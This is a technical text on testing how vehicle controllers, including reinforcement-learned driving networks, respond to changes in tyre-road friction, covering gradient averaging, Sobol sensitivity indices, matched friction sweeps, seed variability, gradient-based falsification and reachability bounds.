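### Averages over many drives

Developers often average gradients over many simulated drives, and opposite effects can then cancel. Suppose one car takes the bend at μ = 0.6 on a line 20 cm outside the centre of the lane, and another takes it 20 cm inside. If μ falls by 0.01, both drift outwards by 8 mm. The first car loses 8 mm of margin and the second gains 8 mm, so the average sensitivity is zero.

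The effect of friction can also change sign between vehicles. A van with wheels 1.55 m apart and its centre of mass 0.9 m above the road lifts its inner wheels at a sideways acceleration of 8.4 m/s², which its tyres can produce only if μ is above 0.86. More friction keeps the car in its lane but makes it easier for the van to tip. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients stops these opposite effects from cancelling but loses their direction. Keeping the separate results and looking at the worst ones is safer.

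Averaging derivatives can also hide jumps, as Suh and colleagues showed with a simple step function. Suppose the friction μ on the bend on a given day follows a normal distribution with mean m = 0.60 and standard deviation σ = 0.05, and an ideal controller fails whenever μ is below 0.51. It then fails on 3.6 percent of drives, and this share rises at a rate of 1.6 percentage points for each 0.01 that m falls. Yet on any one drive, a small change in friction almost never turns success into failure. The individual derivatives therefore have an average of zero and no spread, so the average looks perfectly certain even though it misses the rise in failures.

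An estimate that uses only the outcomes avoids this problem. Let Q_i be 1 if drive i fails and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\frac{dP}{dm} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i\,\frac{\mu_i - m}{\sigma^2}$$

where P is the probability of failure and N the number of drives. The drawback is noise. The true value is −1.6 per unit of m, and with 1,000 drives the estimate typically misses it by about 0.3.

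Replacing the jump with a steep ramp does not help much. If the outcome changes from failure to success over a friction interval of 0.001, the derivative is −1,000 inside the interval and zero elsewhere. Only about one drive in 630 has friction in that interval. A batch of 100 drives has an 85 percent chance of containing none, in which case the average derivative is again exactly zero. If the batch contains one, the average is −10, about six times the true value. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because the average would be correct with unlimited drives but is badly wrong in most batches of realistic size.

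Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, developed a test for such cases. If the outcomes vary a lot between drives, the gradients of a smooth function must vary too. The test accepts the gradients only if

$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; 2(1-c)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\bar g^2$$

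where v̂ is the variance of the gradients, ε_v an allowance for sampling error, ḡ the average gradient and c a tolerance that they set to 0.3. In the example the left side is zero and the right side is about 19, so the test correctly rejects the gradients. But it can only detect jumps that some of the drives cross. If m is 0.70, the controller fails about 7 times in 100,000 drives. A batch of 1,000 drives then has a 93 percent chance of containing no failure, and the test accepts the zero gradient.

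Onoda and colleagues confirmed the bias in tasks that contain obvious jumps, but found that noise was the bigger problem on standard simulated robots, even after they made the contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer. They got good results without testing for jumps by combining the two kinds of estimate and giving more weight to the less noisy one. This is encouraging for training, where the goal is a high average reward and a rare jump has little effect on it. It is less reassuring for safety, because the rare jump may be the failure that the engineer needs to find.

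### Smoothing

The failure probability P smooths a yes-or-no outcome, so it has a useful gradient where the outcome itself has none. The standard deviation of friction sets the amount of smoothing. With a mean friction of 0.70, raising the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.10 raises P from 0.007 percent to 2.9 percent. The higher figure is a legitimate estimate of risk if friction on the road really varies that much. If a developer chose the larger standard deviation to get a better-behaved gradient, the figure mostly reflects that choice.

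Developers can also smooth the physics, as Cai and colleagues did for the transition to full sliding in their tyre model. The simulated car then differs slightly from the one the engineer wanted to study. Suh and colleagues point out that approximating a jump more closely also makes the approximation steeper, which brings back the rare, very large gradients. They suggest starting with a smooth model and making it more realistic as training proceeds. Similarly, for a friction query, an engineer can repeat the calculation with less and less smoothing, and trust the gradient only if it converges and agrees with finite differences in the unsmoothed model.

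## Testing the controller across a range of friction values

A gradient calculated at μ = 1.0 is a poor guide to driving at μ = 0.5, but an engineer can simulate the drive again at the lower value. Repeating the simulation at many friction values takes more computing time than calculating a gradient, but it can reveal jumps and saturation that the gradient does not show.

### The same drive on a different road

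A matched sweep repeats a drive at several friction values and keeps everything else the same, including the road layout, the starting positions of all vehicles, the controller's weights and any random numbers. Let q be the scenario, π the controller and p the condition of the road. If M is the outcome of the drive, the effect of changing the road from a reference condition p₀ to p is

$$\Delta_p M = M(q, \pi, p) - M(q, \pi, p_0)$$

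The two drives start identically but can soon diverge. Once a car slides, its controller gives different commands and the cars behind it react, so the difference in outcome includes all of these effects.

Using the same scenarios for both friction values also removes a lot of noise. Suppose that starting positions make the safety margin vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 cm, while lower friction reduces the margin by 2 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With 100 scenarios for one friction value and a different 100 for the other, the estimated reduction has a standard error of 2.8 cm, which is larger than the effect. With the same 100 scenarios for both, the standard error is 0.1 cm.

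Such a comparison is a finite difference with a much larger step than an engineer would use to approximate a derivative, and it can give a completely different result from the derivative. *SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic simulator in which a car travelling at 17 m/s moved 0.6 m sideways. Its path was identical to the last digit at every tested surface friction from 1.0 down to 0.12, but at 0.05 the car left its lane. The derivative at 1.0 is zero, while a comparison of 1.0 with 0.05 reveals the failure. The simulator's tyres have the same kind of hard cap on force as the capped linear model.

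### When friction matters only at speed

Friction often matters only in combination with something else. On the 80 m bend, a car needs μ = 0.13 at 10 m/s and μ = 0.51 at 20 m/s:

| Speed | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Holds the bend | Holds the bend |
| 20 m/s | Holds the bend | Leaves the road |

An engineer who starts at 10 m/s and μ = 0.8 and changes one quantity at a time would find no failure, and could wrongly conclude that neither speed nor friction matters. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, note that most studies still change one quantity at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* proves geometrically that this practice is inefficient. With ten parameters, all the points tested lie inside a ball that fills only 0.25 percent of the box of possible values.

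Variance-based analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced, varies all the parameters together. Let Y be the outcome, X_j one parameter and X_{~j} all the others, and assume that the parameters are independent. The first-order effect S_j and the total effect T_j are

$$S_j = \frac{V\bigl(E(Y \mid X_j)\bigr)}{V(Y)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{E\bigl(V(Y \mid X_{\sim j})\bigr)}{V(Y)}$$

where E is an average and V a variance. S_j is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed X_j. T_j is the fraction that would remain if someone fixed everything else. The gap between them comes from interactions.

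In the example, let Y be 1 if the car leaves the road and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations of friction and speed equally likely. The variance of Y is then 3/16. The failure rate is 1/2 at μ = 0.4 and 0 at μ = 0.8. The variance of these two rates is 1/16, so friction has a first-order effect of (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3. The total effect uses the variance that friction causes when speed is fixed. This variance is 0 at 10 m/s and 1/4 at 20 m/s, or 1/8 on average, so friction has a total effect of (1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3. Half of the total effect comes from the interaction with speed.

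These values depend on how often each condition occurs. If only a tenth of the drives have μ = 0.4, the total effect of friction rises from 0.67 to 0.95 and that of speed falls to 0.53, although the physics is the same.

A parameter can affect the margin and still have a first-order effect of zero. In the previous section, lowering μ from 0.60 to 0.59 reduced one car's margin by 8 mm and increased another's by 8 mm because the cars took different lines. If both cars and both friction values are equally likely, the average margin is the same at each friction value, so S is 0 for friction, but T is 0.5.

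Matched pairs are also what an engineer needs to estimate total effects. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, use

$$T_j \approx \frac{1}{2N\,V(Y)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i - Y_i'\bigr)^2$$

where run Y_i′ repeats run Y_i with a new value of X_j alone. For k parameters this takes N(k + 1) runs, so 1,000 pairs for each of five parameters would take 6,000 simulated drives. Salzwedel, Iatropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis toward Differential Braking as Backup Steering Functionality*, recently calculated total effects for a car that steers by braking individual wheels after its steering fails. They varied chassis parameters, and the rear tyres' cornering stiffness was among the influential ones.

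If the simulator returns gradients, there is a cheaper way to rule out unimportant parameters. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, explain that the total effect cannot exceed

$$T_j \le \frac{C_j}{V(Y)}\,E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_j}\right)^2\right]$$

where C_j depends on the distribution of X_j. It is w²/π² for a uniform distribution of width w. The inequality requires an outcome without jumps. For an ideal controller with the capped tyre, the derivative is zero at almost every friction value, and the formula would wrongly give a total effect of zero.

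Variance can also be a poor measure of risk. Puy and colleagues point out that it may not represent uncertainty well when the outcomes are highly skewed. A controller that drives well on almost every road and fails badly on a few has highly skewed outcomes, so testers should report the failures themselves alongside any Sobol effects.

### A lane change with a conventional controller

*ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (Schubert, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) combined a sweep over driving conditions with a sensitivity analysis based on derivatives. It studied a model predictive controller without learned parts, whose internal car model has 10 state variables, 49 parameters and Magic Formula tyres. In simulation, the car moved 4 m sideways into the next lane of a straight road. The study covered friction coefficients from 0.25 to 1.1,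 speeds up to 130 km/h and acceleration limits up to 6 m/s².

For each drive, they solved the car model's sensitivity equation to find how sensitive the yaw rate, forward speed and sideways speed were to the mass, the yaw inertia, the distance from the centre of mass to the front axle, and the friction. They then scaled these 12 sensitivities to make them comparable and added up their absolute values.

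At μ = 1, the sum rose steadily with both speed and the acceleration limit. At 50 km/h and a limit of 3 m/s², it hardly changed across the higher friction values but rose sharply at 0.4 and below. At μ = 0.3, it was much higher than at any speed or acceleration limit tested at μ = 1, and the steering angles began to change abruptly. The rise makes sense there because a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² uses 76 percent of the grip at μ = 0.4 and slightly more than all of it at μ = 0.3.

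Low friction thus ranks first among the driving conditions. The study doesn't rank the four car parameters because the sum combines them. In the published results, only one condition changes at a time, so none combines low friction with high speed. Schubert and colleagues were studying how errors in the controller's internal model spread, so their equation holds the steering commands fixed. Holding them fixed can greatly overstate how far friction moves a car whose controller responds, as the single-tyre example in an earlier section showed.

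### Twelve cars and a closed lane

Zhu and colleagues ran a much larger sweep with learned controllers. Twelve cars drive along a straight two-lane road whose right lane closes after 150 m. Five of them start in the closing lane and have to merge. All twelve use the same controller, which sets acceleration as well as steering. The 21 road conditions are:

- a flat reference road with a surface friction of 1.0
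- eight lower friction values, from 0.70 to 0.05, on the closing lane between 40 and 180 m
- eight slopes, from 4 percent uphill to 8 percent downhill
- four combinations of slope and low friction

The simulator multiplies surface friction by a grip factor of 1.05 to get μ.

The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving in simulation. One group trained on ordinary roads. A second group started from that training and continued on slippery and hilly roads. A third did the same with a preview of friction and slope up to 40 m ahead. Each group contains four networks that differ only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training. Each network drove in 1,024 matched worlds (sets of starting positions and speeds) per condition. Two conventional planners drove in only 32 of these worlds because one of them took about 70 times as much computing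 time as a network.

A car passes if it crosses a line 20 m beyond the start of the closure without first colliding, leaving the road, entering the closed part of the lane or overturning. The table shows how much the share of passing cars fell when surface friction dropped from 1.0 to 0.18.

| Training | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
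| Slippery and hilly roads | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| The same, with preview | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Every network's pass rate fell from its level on the reference road, by 6 to 90 percentage points. On that road, at least 96 percent of cars passed with seeds 0 to 2, but only 28 to 53 percent passed with seed 3, because a car weaving at around 30 m/s rolled over in nearly every world. The seed 3 pass rates had less room to fall, so a small drop is a sign of good driving only if the pass rate started high.

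The passage rates of the two conventional planners fell by 0.18 and 0.19, from 0.68 and 1.00. These planners also drove more slowly on average than the networks. The abstract highlights an 18 percent drop in passage, which is close to these two results and well below the mean drop for any group of networks. At the two lowest friction values, the better planner got just over half of the cars through, more than any other controller.

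Slopes had much less effect. Seven of the twelve networks changed by at most 0.011 on any slope, and the largest fall was 0.15, on the 8 percent descent. But that descent changes the car's maximum braking by only about 8 percent, while a surface friction of 0.25 reduces it by about 74 percent. Combining a slope with low friction produced no consistent interaction.

The networks with a preview did not slow down for the slippery patch. Their speed 20 m before it was at most 0.2 m/s lower than on the reference road, and sometimes higher. They had enough warning, since a car at 16 m/s can stop in 12.5 m on the reference surface. They did slow by 1.0 to 2.4 m/s before the steepest descent, so they had learned to use at least part of the preview. In an earlier test on other roads, replacing the preview with normal values lowered the success rate by 0.016 to 0.038 on three of the four slippery layouts.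 Yet a constant false reading of 0.3 was about as safe as the true preview. Accurate friction information therefore does not guarantee that a network will brake in time.

### How much of the loss is real

The size of these losses depends heavily on a rule in the simulator. When a car overturns or drives off the map, its world restarts, and every car that has not yet crossed the line counts as a failure. At a surface friction of 0.18, about 12 percent of the cars with networks trained on ordinary roads failed through their own driving. Another 64 percent had not yet crossed when a different car ended the run. These restarts also explain most of the loss in the open lane, where the surface was unchanged. Passage there fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.28–0.62, while collisions rose only from about 1 percent to 3–6 percent.

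Restarts also distort the results on the slipperiest roads. For seed 0 of the networks trained on ordinary roads, the loss fell from 0.90 at a surface friction of 0.18 to 0.82 at 0.05. Driving in the closing lane did not improve, so Zhu and colleagues attribute such reversals to fewer restarts.

Near-collisions give clearer evidence of danger. At every surface friction of 0.12 or below, all twelve networks had more cars come within 1.5 seconds of a collision before their first failure, even though the cars drove for much less time before failing, which would normally reduce the count. Cars that needed more grip for braking than cornering left available were 11 to 30 times as likely to fail a second or two later. This is only an association, but it supports recording grip utilisation during a sweep.

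The matching is also imperfect for individual worlds. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same 64 worlds at a surface friction of 0.18 in batches of different sizes, 70 to 112 of the 768 car outcomes changed. Repeating a run with the same batch size changed at most two outcomes. The average passage rate changed by no more than 0.03, so the averages are much more reliable than any single pair of drives. But the averages come from one road layout and one network design, in a simulator that nobody has calibrated against real cars.

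### Why one trained network is not enough

The seed mattered more than the training method. At a surface friction of 0.18, the losses within each group differed by 0.41 to 0.76 between seeds, while the group means differed by at most 0.31. A developer who trained one network on ordinary roads and another on slippery and hilly roads, using one of the table's four seeds for each, could get any of 16 pairs. In 6 of them, the network trained on ordinary roads would have the lower loss, and the developer would conclude that the extra training did harm.

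Simulating more worlds does not show how the next network from the same training program would perform. With 1,024 worlds, the choice of worlds adds an uncertainty of at most about 0.03 to one network's passage rate. The preview reduced the loss by 0.72, 0.13, 0.01 and 0.05 for the four seeds. If that average and spread held, it would take about eleven seeds for a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean reduction to exclude zero.

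*SceneFactory* (2026), the simulator's predecessor, compared only one network with friction information and one without. Their success rates differed by at most 0.8 percentage points on dry and moderately wet roads. This is weak evidence that friction information doesn't help, because another seed could have given a different result. At a friction coefficient of about 0.001, both networks succeeded only about 8 percent of the time, since hardly any controller could steer or brake there.

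Tests on ordinary roads can hide these differences. The three networks that trained on ordinary roads with seeds 0 to 2 had passage rates of 0.98 or 0.99 on the reference road, but their rates were 0.30 to 0.90 lower on the slippery one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that, in many other applications too, networks that differed only in their seed did equally well on standard tests but performed differently on harder ones. The driving planner in *CLOVER* (2026) was trained with three seeds, and its scores on a standard benchmark differed by less than 0.02 points, but the three versions might still perform differently on ice.

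Repeating the training with the same settings may not reproduce the same network. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), identically configured training runs on a simulated racing task differed by up to 47 percent in reward. A sweep is therefore evidence about the particular network tested, and a developer who retrains the controller has to run the sweep again.

### Friction values that nobody tested

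Testing ten evenly spaced friction values from 0.55 to 1.0, which are 0.05 apart, would find any continuous band of failures wider than 0.05 within that range. But a controller that fails only between 0.56 and 0.59 would pass all ten tests. Ruling out failures between the tested values requires a guaranteed bound on the margin's sensitivity to friction, as in the previous section. With a bound of 8 m per unit of μ, for example, a margin of 0.20 m at two neighbouring values cannot turn negative between them.

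The capped tyre in SceneFactory-3D is an exception. If a controller does not observe friction and no tyre reaches its limit during a drive, lowering the cap changes nothing until the cap reaches the largest tyre force in that drive. The 0.6 m sideways move needed an acceleration of about 0.95 m/s², so its path should be the same at every surface friction from 1.0 down to about 0.09, including untested values. With a brush tyre, every change in friction changes the path at least slightly, so one drive cannot stand in for untested values in this way.

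A sweep gives very little assurance about friction below the lowest value tested. The seed-2 network with extra training on slippery roads lost almost nothing down to a surface friction of 0.25, but it lost 0.07 at 0.18, 0.38 at 0.12 and 0.69 at 0.08. A sweep that stopped at 0.25 would have made the network look unaffected by friction. The losses began roughly at 0.2, the lowest surface friction in its extra training.

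*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested a learned controller that had to spin a car through 180 degrees. The controller reportedly succeeded 90 percent of the time under training conditions, but it completed the turn in only 18.7 percent of 1,152 trials with different weather, road friction, waiting times and control settings. Because the trials varied several things at once, the overall success rate does not isolate the effect of friction.

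## Using gradients to search for failures

Most runs in a fixed grid of test drives cover conditions in which the car is safe. Falsification searches for a condition under which a system breaks a stated requirement, and it can use the result of each drive to choose the next one. If the simulator returns derivatives, they show which change in conditions would shrink the safety margin fastest.

### Moving towards a smaller margin

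Let p = (μ, v, y₀, m) contain the friction coefficient, the speed, the car's starting position across the lane, and its mass including the load. Each has a lower and an upper bound, and together these bounds form a box P. Falsification then becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_{p \in P} M(p), \qquad \text{with a failure wherever } M(p) < 0$$

A simple method is projected gradient descent with random restarts:

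1. Rescale each parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and call the rescaled values z.
2. Pick a random z, simulate the drive, and calculate the margin and its gradient.
3. If the margin is negative, save the drive and stop.
4. Otherwise move to z − η∇M, where η is the step size. If a value leaves the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest bound.
5. Simulate again. If the margin fell, continue from the new point with a larger η. If it did not, go back and try a smaller η.
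6. When progress stops, return to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

As an example, take the car with brush-model tyres on the 80 m bend. Its controller chooses the slip angle that would be right at μ = 1.0 for the current speed, then adds 0.02 radians for each metre that the car drifts outwards. If α(μ, v) is the slip angle that the bend requires, the margin once the car has settled is

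$$M(\mu, v) = 0.85 - \frac{\alpha(\mu, v) - \alpha(1.0, v)}{0.02}, \qquad \alpha(\mu, v) = \frac{3\mu}{20}\left(1 - \sqrt[3]{1 - \frac{v^2}{\mu g R}}\right)$$

Let μ range from 0.52 to 1.0 and speed from 10 to 20 m/s, so that the tyres always have enough grip for the bend. Suppose the random starting point is μ = 0.70 at 18 m/s, where the margin is 0.72 m and its derivatives are 0.74 m per unit of μ and −0.044 m per m/s. Multiplying the derivatives by the widths of the two ranges, 0.48 and 10, gives a rescaled gradient of (0.36, −0.44).

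With η = 0.5, the rescaled friction falls from 0.375 to 0.197, which corresponds to μ = 0.61. The rescaled speed rises from 0.80 to 1.02, so the program sets it to 1, or 20 m/s. The margin there is 0.38 m. A second step with the same η reaches μ = 0.52 at 20 m/s, where the margin is −0.41 m. The search has found a failure in three drives, although failures occupy only about 1/800 of the box.

This example is easy because the margin shrinks steadily towards one corner of the box. With four parameters, the box has only 16 corners, and testing those first would also have found the failure. If the controller also failed in a narrow band around μ = 0.85, a search that started at 0.70 would move away from it. Restarts help only if one begins close enough to the band. Where the gradient is zero or misleading, the method is no better than random sampling.

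### How much gradients help

Three published tests suggest that gradients can help a great deal, though none varied tyre friction. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) varied the steam flow into a condenser that a neural network controls. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) varied the steering and acceleration of the cars around a learned driving system. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) varied a pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in an approaching car's sensors.

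| Test | Measure of success | With gradients | Best result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser | Searches that found a failure | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Surrounding traffic | Scenarios that led to a collision | 82.5% | 68.3% |
| Pedestrian crossing | Sampled drives that failed | 78% | 17% |

Gray-box testing requires some information from inside a system, but not its full equations. Yaghoubi and Fainekos use linear approximations of the closed loop along a simulated run, which common modelling software can supply. Their program finds the moment when the run comes closest to breaking the requirement. It then works backwards, as in reverse-mode differentiation, to calculate how the input, in this case steam flow, should change at each earlier moment.

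Gradient descent alone found no failures. From three different starting inputs, it cut the margin from about 0.2 to less than 0.001, but never below zero. It found failures only when combined with random sampling or simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. These combinations needed an average of 87 and 62 simulations, respectively, while the same two methods without gradients found no failures in 600. The failures were slight, with the pressure leaving its permitted range, which was 0.5 wide, by less than 0.002 on average.

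With four surrounding cars, Hanselmann and colleagues' search adjusts 640 numbers, two commands per car at each of 80 time steps. Every method had three minutes of computing time per scenario. Random search caused collisions in 66.7 percent of scenarios, almost as many as the best gradient-free method. Many of these failures were therefore easy to find.

To save time, they leave the tested driving system's reactions to other cars out of the gradient, although the simulation includes them. Adding these reactions to the gradient made each step about 70 percent slower and lowered the success rate to 75.8 percent. Leaving them out would be riskier in a search over friction, where it can greatly overstate friction's effect, as in the earlier single-tyre example. Their vehicle model, like Waymax's, has no tyre forces.

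Falsification often returns only one failure, and it may be an extreme one. In the bend example, the search ended at the lowest friction and the highest speed, a combination that may hardly ever occur. Delecki and colleagues instead sample many failures according to how likely they are. If x is a set of disturbances, p(x) its probability density and Δ(x) its distance from failure (zero if the drive fails), they sample from a density proportional to

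$$p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta(x)^2}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

The second factor is 1 for failures and falls quickly for safe drives, at a rate set by the small constant ε. It gives the density a slope towards failure. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to take long steps, follows this slope. Of 20,000 sampled drives, about 15,600 ended in a collision, compared with about 10 of 20,000 with ordinary random sampling. Some collisions came from the pedestrian moving sideways, and the gradient-free methods missed these.

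The car in that test used a conventional braking formula. In another test, a neural network balanced a pendulum against random pushes. When the search used gradients, 98 percent of its samples were failures, compared with at most 0.3 percent without them. To apply the method to friction, an engineer would need a realistic distribution of μ, because that distribution determines which failures count as likely.

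### Working back from an unsafe state

Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, start from a dangerous end state and ask how the starting state would have to change to reach it. Suppose a run from x₀ reaches x_t at time t, and a run from x₀′ reaches x_t + w. The inverse sensitivity is

$$\Phi^{-1}(x_t, w, t) = x_0' - x_0$$

Here "sensitivity" means a finite difference between two runs, not a derivative. A neural network learns this sensitivity function from recorded runs. The program then simulates a run, measures how far it ends from the target, corrects the starting state and repeats. After five corrections, the remaining distance was about 1 to 31 percent of the original, depending on the system and the target.

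Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) improved the method in *NExG* by learning only the direction of small corrections. On 20 systems with neural-network controllers, NExG's average remaining distance was 0.3 to 3.9 percent, compared with 4.3 to 22.5 percent for NeuralExplorer. They also compared NExG with S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool that searches by random sampling. The average final margin was negative on 17 of the 20 systems with NExG and on 9 with S-TaLiRo. NExG averaged 3 to 34 simulations per search and S-TaLiRo 8 to 150, but NExG also needed 440 simulations for training on each system. NExG therefore saves simulations only if engineers run many searches on the same controller.

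Both methods varied only the starting state. Friction could be added as an extra state that stays constant during the run, but neither paper tests this. Changing the starting state also has little lasting effect on a car with good lane keeping. If only 5 percent of a starting offset remains after a few seconds, shifting the final position by 0.85 m would require starting 17 m to the side. Friction acts throughout the drive, so its effect does not fade in this way.

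### Searching a learned copy

Real cars and many simulators do not provide derivatives, so surrogate-based falsification trains a differentiable model of the system on a few recorded runs. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026), a neural network learns how quickly each state changes, and a second program turns the network into a short formula. An optimiser then searches for the input that gives the smallest margin under that formula, and the original system runs with this input. If it does not fail, the new run is added to the training data and the process repeats.

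The test system is a magnet that a neural network holds at a target height, and the search varies the target over time. For the first two requirements, the method found a failure in all ten attempts, using on average 3.0 and 2.4 runs of the original system. For the third, it succeeded in six of ten attempts, each limited to ten runs. Random inputs also broke the first requirement every time but took 39 runs on average, while FReaK, another tool that learns a copy of the system, took 2. FReaK broke the third requirement in all ten attempts but needed more than 160 runs on average.

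*Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification* (Kötz and Åkesson, 2026) extends the method to systems that switch between modes, as a car does when stability control intervenes. In its test, four cars follow a leader along a straight road using simple rules, and the search varies the leader's throttle and brake. For four of the six requirements, every attempt found a failure, after 3 to 11 runs on average. Random sampling took 12 to 37, roughly two to six times as many. The test involved no steering or tyre friction.

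A learned copy is reliable only near the runs that trained it. If it was trained on gentle driving on dry asphalt, it could predict that the car will hold a bend on ice. It could also predict failures that the original system does not have. Replaying each predicted failure in the original system exposes these false alarms, but it cannot reveal real failures that the copy misses. Failures found by smoothing the tyre model, substituting artificial gradients or using a simpler vehicle also need to be replayed in the original system. If the margin is only slightly negative, the engineer should also replay the drive with a smaller time step, because numerical error could account for the failure.

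### What a search can prove

If the controller fails again when a counterexample is rerun in the original simulator, this proves that the controller breaks the requirement in that simulator at those exact values. It does not show how often the failure would occur or whether a real car would fail too.

Developers can also train on the failures they find. When Hanselmann and colleagues mixed the failures they found with ordinary driving data, the collision rate on separate hand-written intersection tests fell from 17.5 to 8.1 percent. Extra training on ordinary data alone gave a rate of 19.5 percent. On held-out generated scenarios, however, extra training on ordinary data alone cut the collision rate from 100 to 57 percent. The search had tailored those scenarios to the old network, so even unrelated retraining made many of them harmless. Passing the old counterexamples is therefore weak evidence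 that a retrained controller is safe, and developers need to repeat the search after retraining.

A search that finds no failures does not show that the untried conditions are safe. One requirement in the car-following test concerns the gap between the last two cars. Kötz and Åkesson's method found no failure of this requirement in five attempts of 20 runs each, and random sampling found none in ten attempts with a budget of 1,500 runs each. But FReaK found one in each of its ten attempts, after about 1,350 runs on average.

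Only a proof can rule out failures everywhere in the box, but random drives support a weaker, statistical statement. If 1,000 independent random drives from the box all succeed, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that failures fill less than 0.3 percent of it. The failures in the bend example fill about 0.12 percent, and 1,000 random drives would miss them all about 30 percent of the time. A gradient search doesn't support this kind of statement, because each drive depends on the one before.

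### Failures that no controller could avoid

If the friction range in the bend example went down to 0.2, about 13 percent of the box would require more grip than the road provides. The search would probably end on ice at 20 m/s, and we would learn nothing about the controller. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, make the same point about the requirement not to crash, which no controller can meet if a slow car cuts in closely enough.

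One remedy is to search only where v² ≤ μgR, but this does not remove every impossible case. At μ = 0.52 and 20 m/s, the tyres can produce only 0.1 m/s² more lateral acceleration than the bend requires. If the car starts in the middle of the lane but is already drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s, it will drift another 1.2 m and leave the lane even if it uses all its grip.

Chou and colleagues use a stricter test, the controlled invariant set. From every state x in such a set S, some command u keeps the next state in S, whatever disturbance d occurs within stated bounds:

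$$\forall x \in S \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall d: \quad F(x, u, d) \in S$$

Here F gives the next state. If S contains only safe states, any failure that starts inside it is the controller's fault. A second calculation gives the states from which disturbances can force a failure no matter which controller is used. Both calculations can be conservative, so some states may fall in neither set.

One study started cruise controllers inside a set of states from which a crash could be avoided, then made the car ahead brake as hard as the study's model allowed. The simplest controller crashed every time, and one that planned two seconds ahead crashed in 13 to 14 percent of tests. However, the study's lane-keeping model uses linear tyres with no friction limit. It allows turns that need a sideways acceleration of 5.4 m/s², which real tyres can supply only if μ is at least 0.55. A search over friction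 would need a tyre model with a friction limit and a separate set of safe starting states for each friction value.

Running a reference controller in the same conditions takes less computation. Hanselmann and colleagues used a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the surrounding traffic, and it could not avoid the collision in about 20 percent of the generated scenarios. If the reference succeeds, the learned controller's failure was avoidable. It may have been avoidable even if the reference fails, because a better controller might exist. If the reference steering controller knows μ exactly, its success shows only that the failure was avoidable with that knowledge, which the learned controller may not have had.

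An engineer can build this check into the search by minimising M(p) only where the reference controller's margin is positive. The excluded failures are still worth recording, because the software that chose the speed may have caused them.

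## Proving safety for every friction value in an interval

To rule out failures at untested friction values, an engineer needs a bound on the safety margin's sensitivity to friction over the whole interval, not only the margin's gradient at one value.

The controller from the previous section uses the correct slip angle for μ = 1.0 and adds 0.02 radians for each metre the car drifts outwards. On the 80 m bend at 20 m/s, its settled margin falls from 0.85 m at μ = 1.0 to 0.04 m at μ = 0.55, while the margin's gradient with respect to μ rises from 0.46 to 8.9 m per unit of μ.

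In the brush model, this gradient grows steadily as friction falls, so 9 m per unit is a guaranteed bound for the whole interval from 0.55 to 1.0. A drive with a margin of M metres then rules out failure within M/9 of the tested friction value. Four drives cover the interval:

| Friction tested | Margin | Friction values covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.18 m | 0.55–0.59 |
| 0.64 | 0.46 m | 0.59–0.69 |
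| 0.76 | 0.67 m | 0.69–0.83 |
| 0.92 | 0.81 m | 0.83–1.00 |

### When the lowest friction is the worst

In this example, a single drive at a friction value of 0.55 would also prove the whole interval safe. The margin increases with friction throughout the interval, so it is smallest at 0.55, and a drive there has 0.04 m to spare.

*Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (Meyer, Coogan and Arcak, 2018) applies this idea to systems with several uncertain starting values and parameters. The method encloses the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can get to, in a box. If each sensitivity keeps its sign over the whole set of starting values and parameters, the largest and smallest values of each state variable occur at corners of that set, and the signs show which corners. With n state variables, finding the smallest box that contains the reachable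 set takes between 2 and 2n simulations.

If a sensitivity can change sign, the corner values need a correction. Let Φ(p) be the outcome for a parameter p between p̲ and p̄, and suppose its sensitivity lies between −a and b, where a is positive and no larger than b. Then Φ(p) + ap never decreases as p rises, and it follows that

$$\Phi(\underline p) - a(\overline p - \underline p) \;\le\; \Phi(p) \;\le\; \Phi(\overline p) + a(\overline p - \underline p)$$

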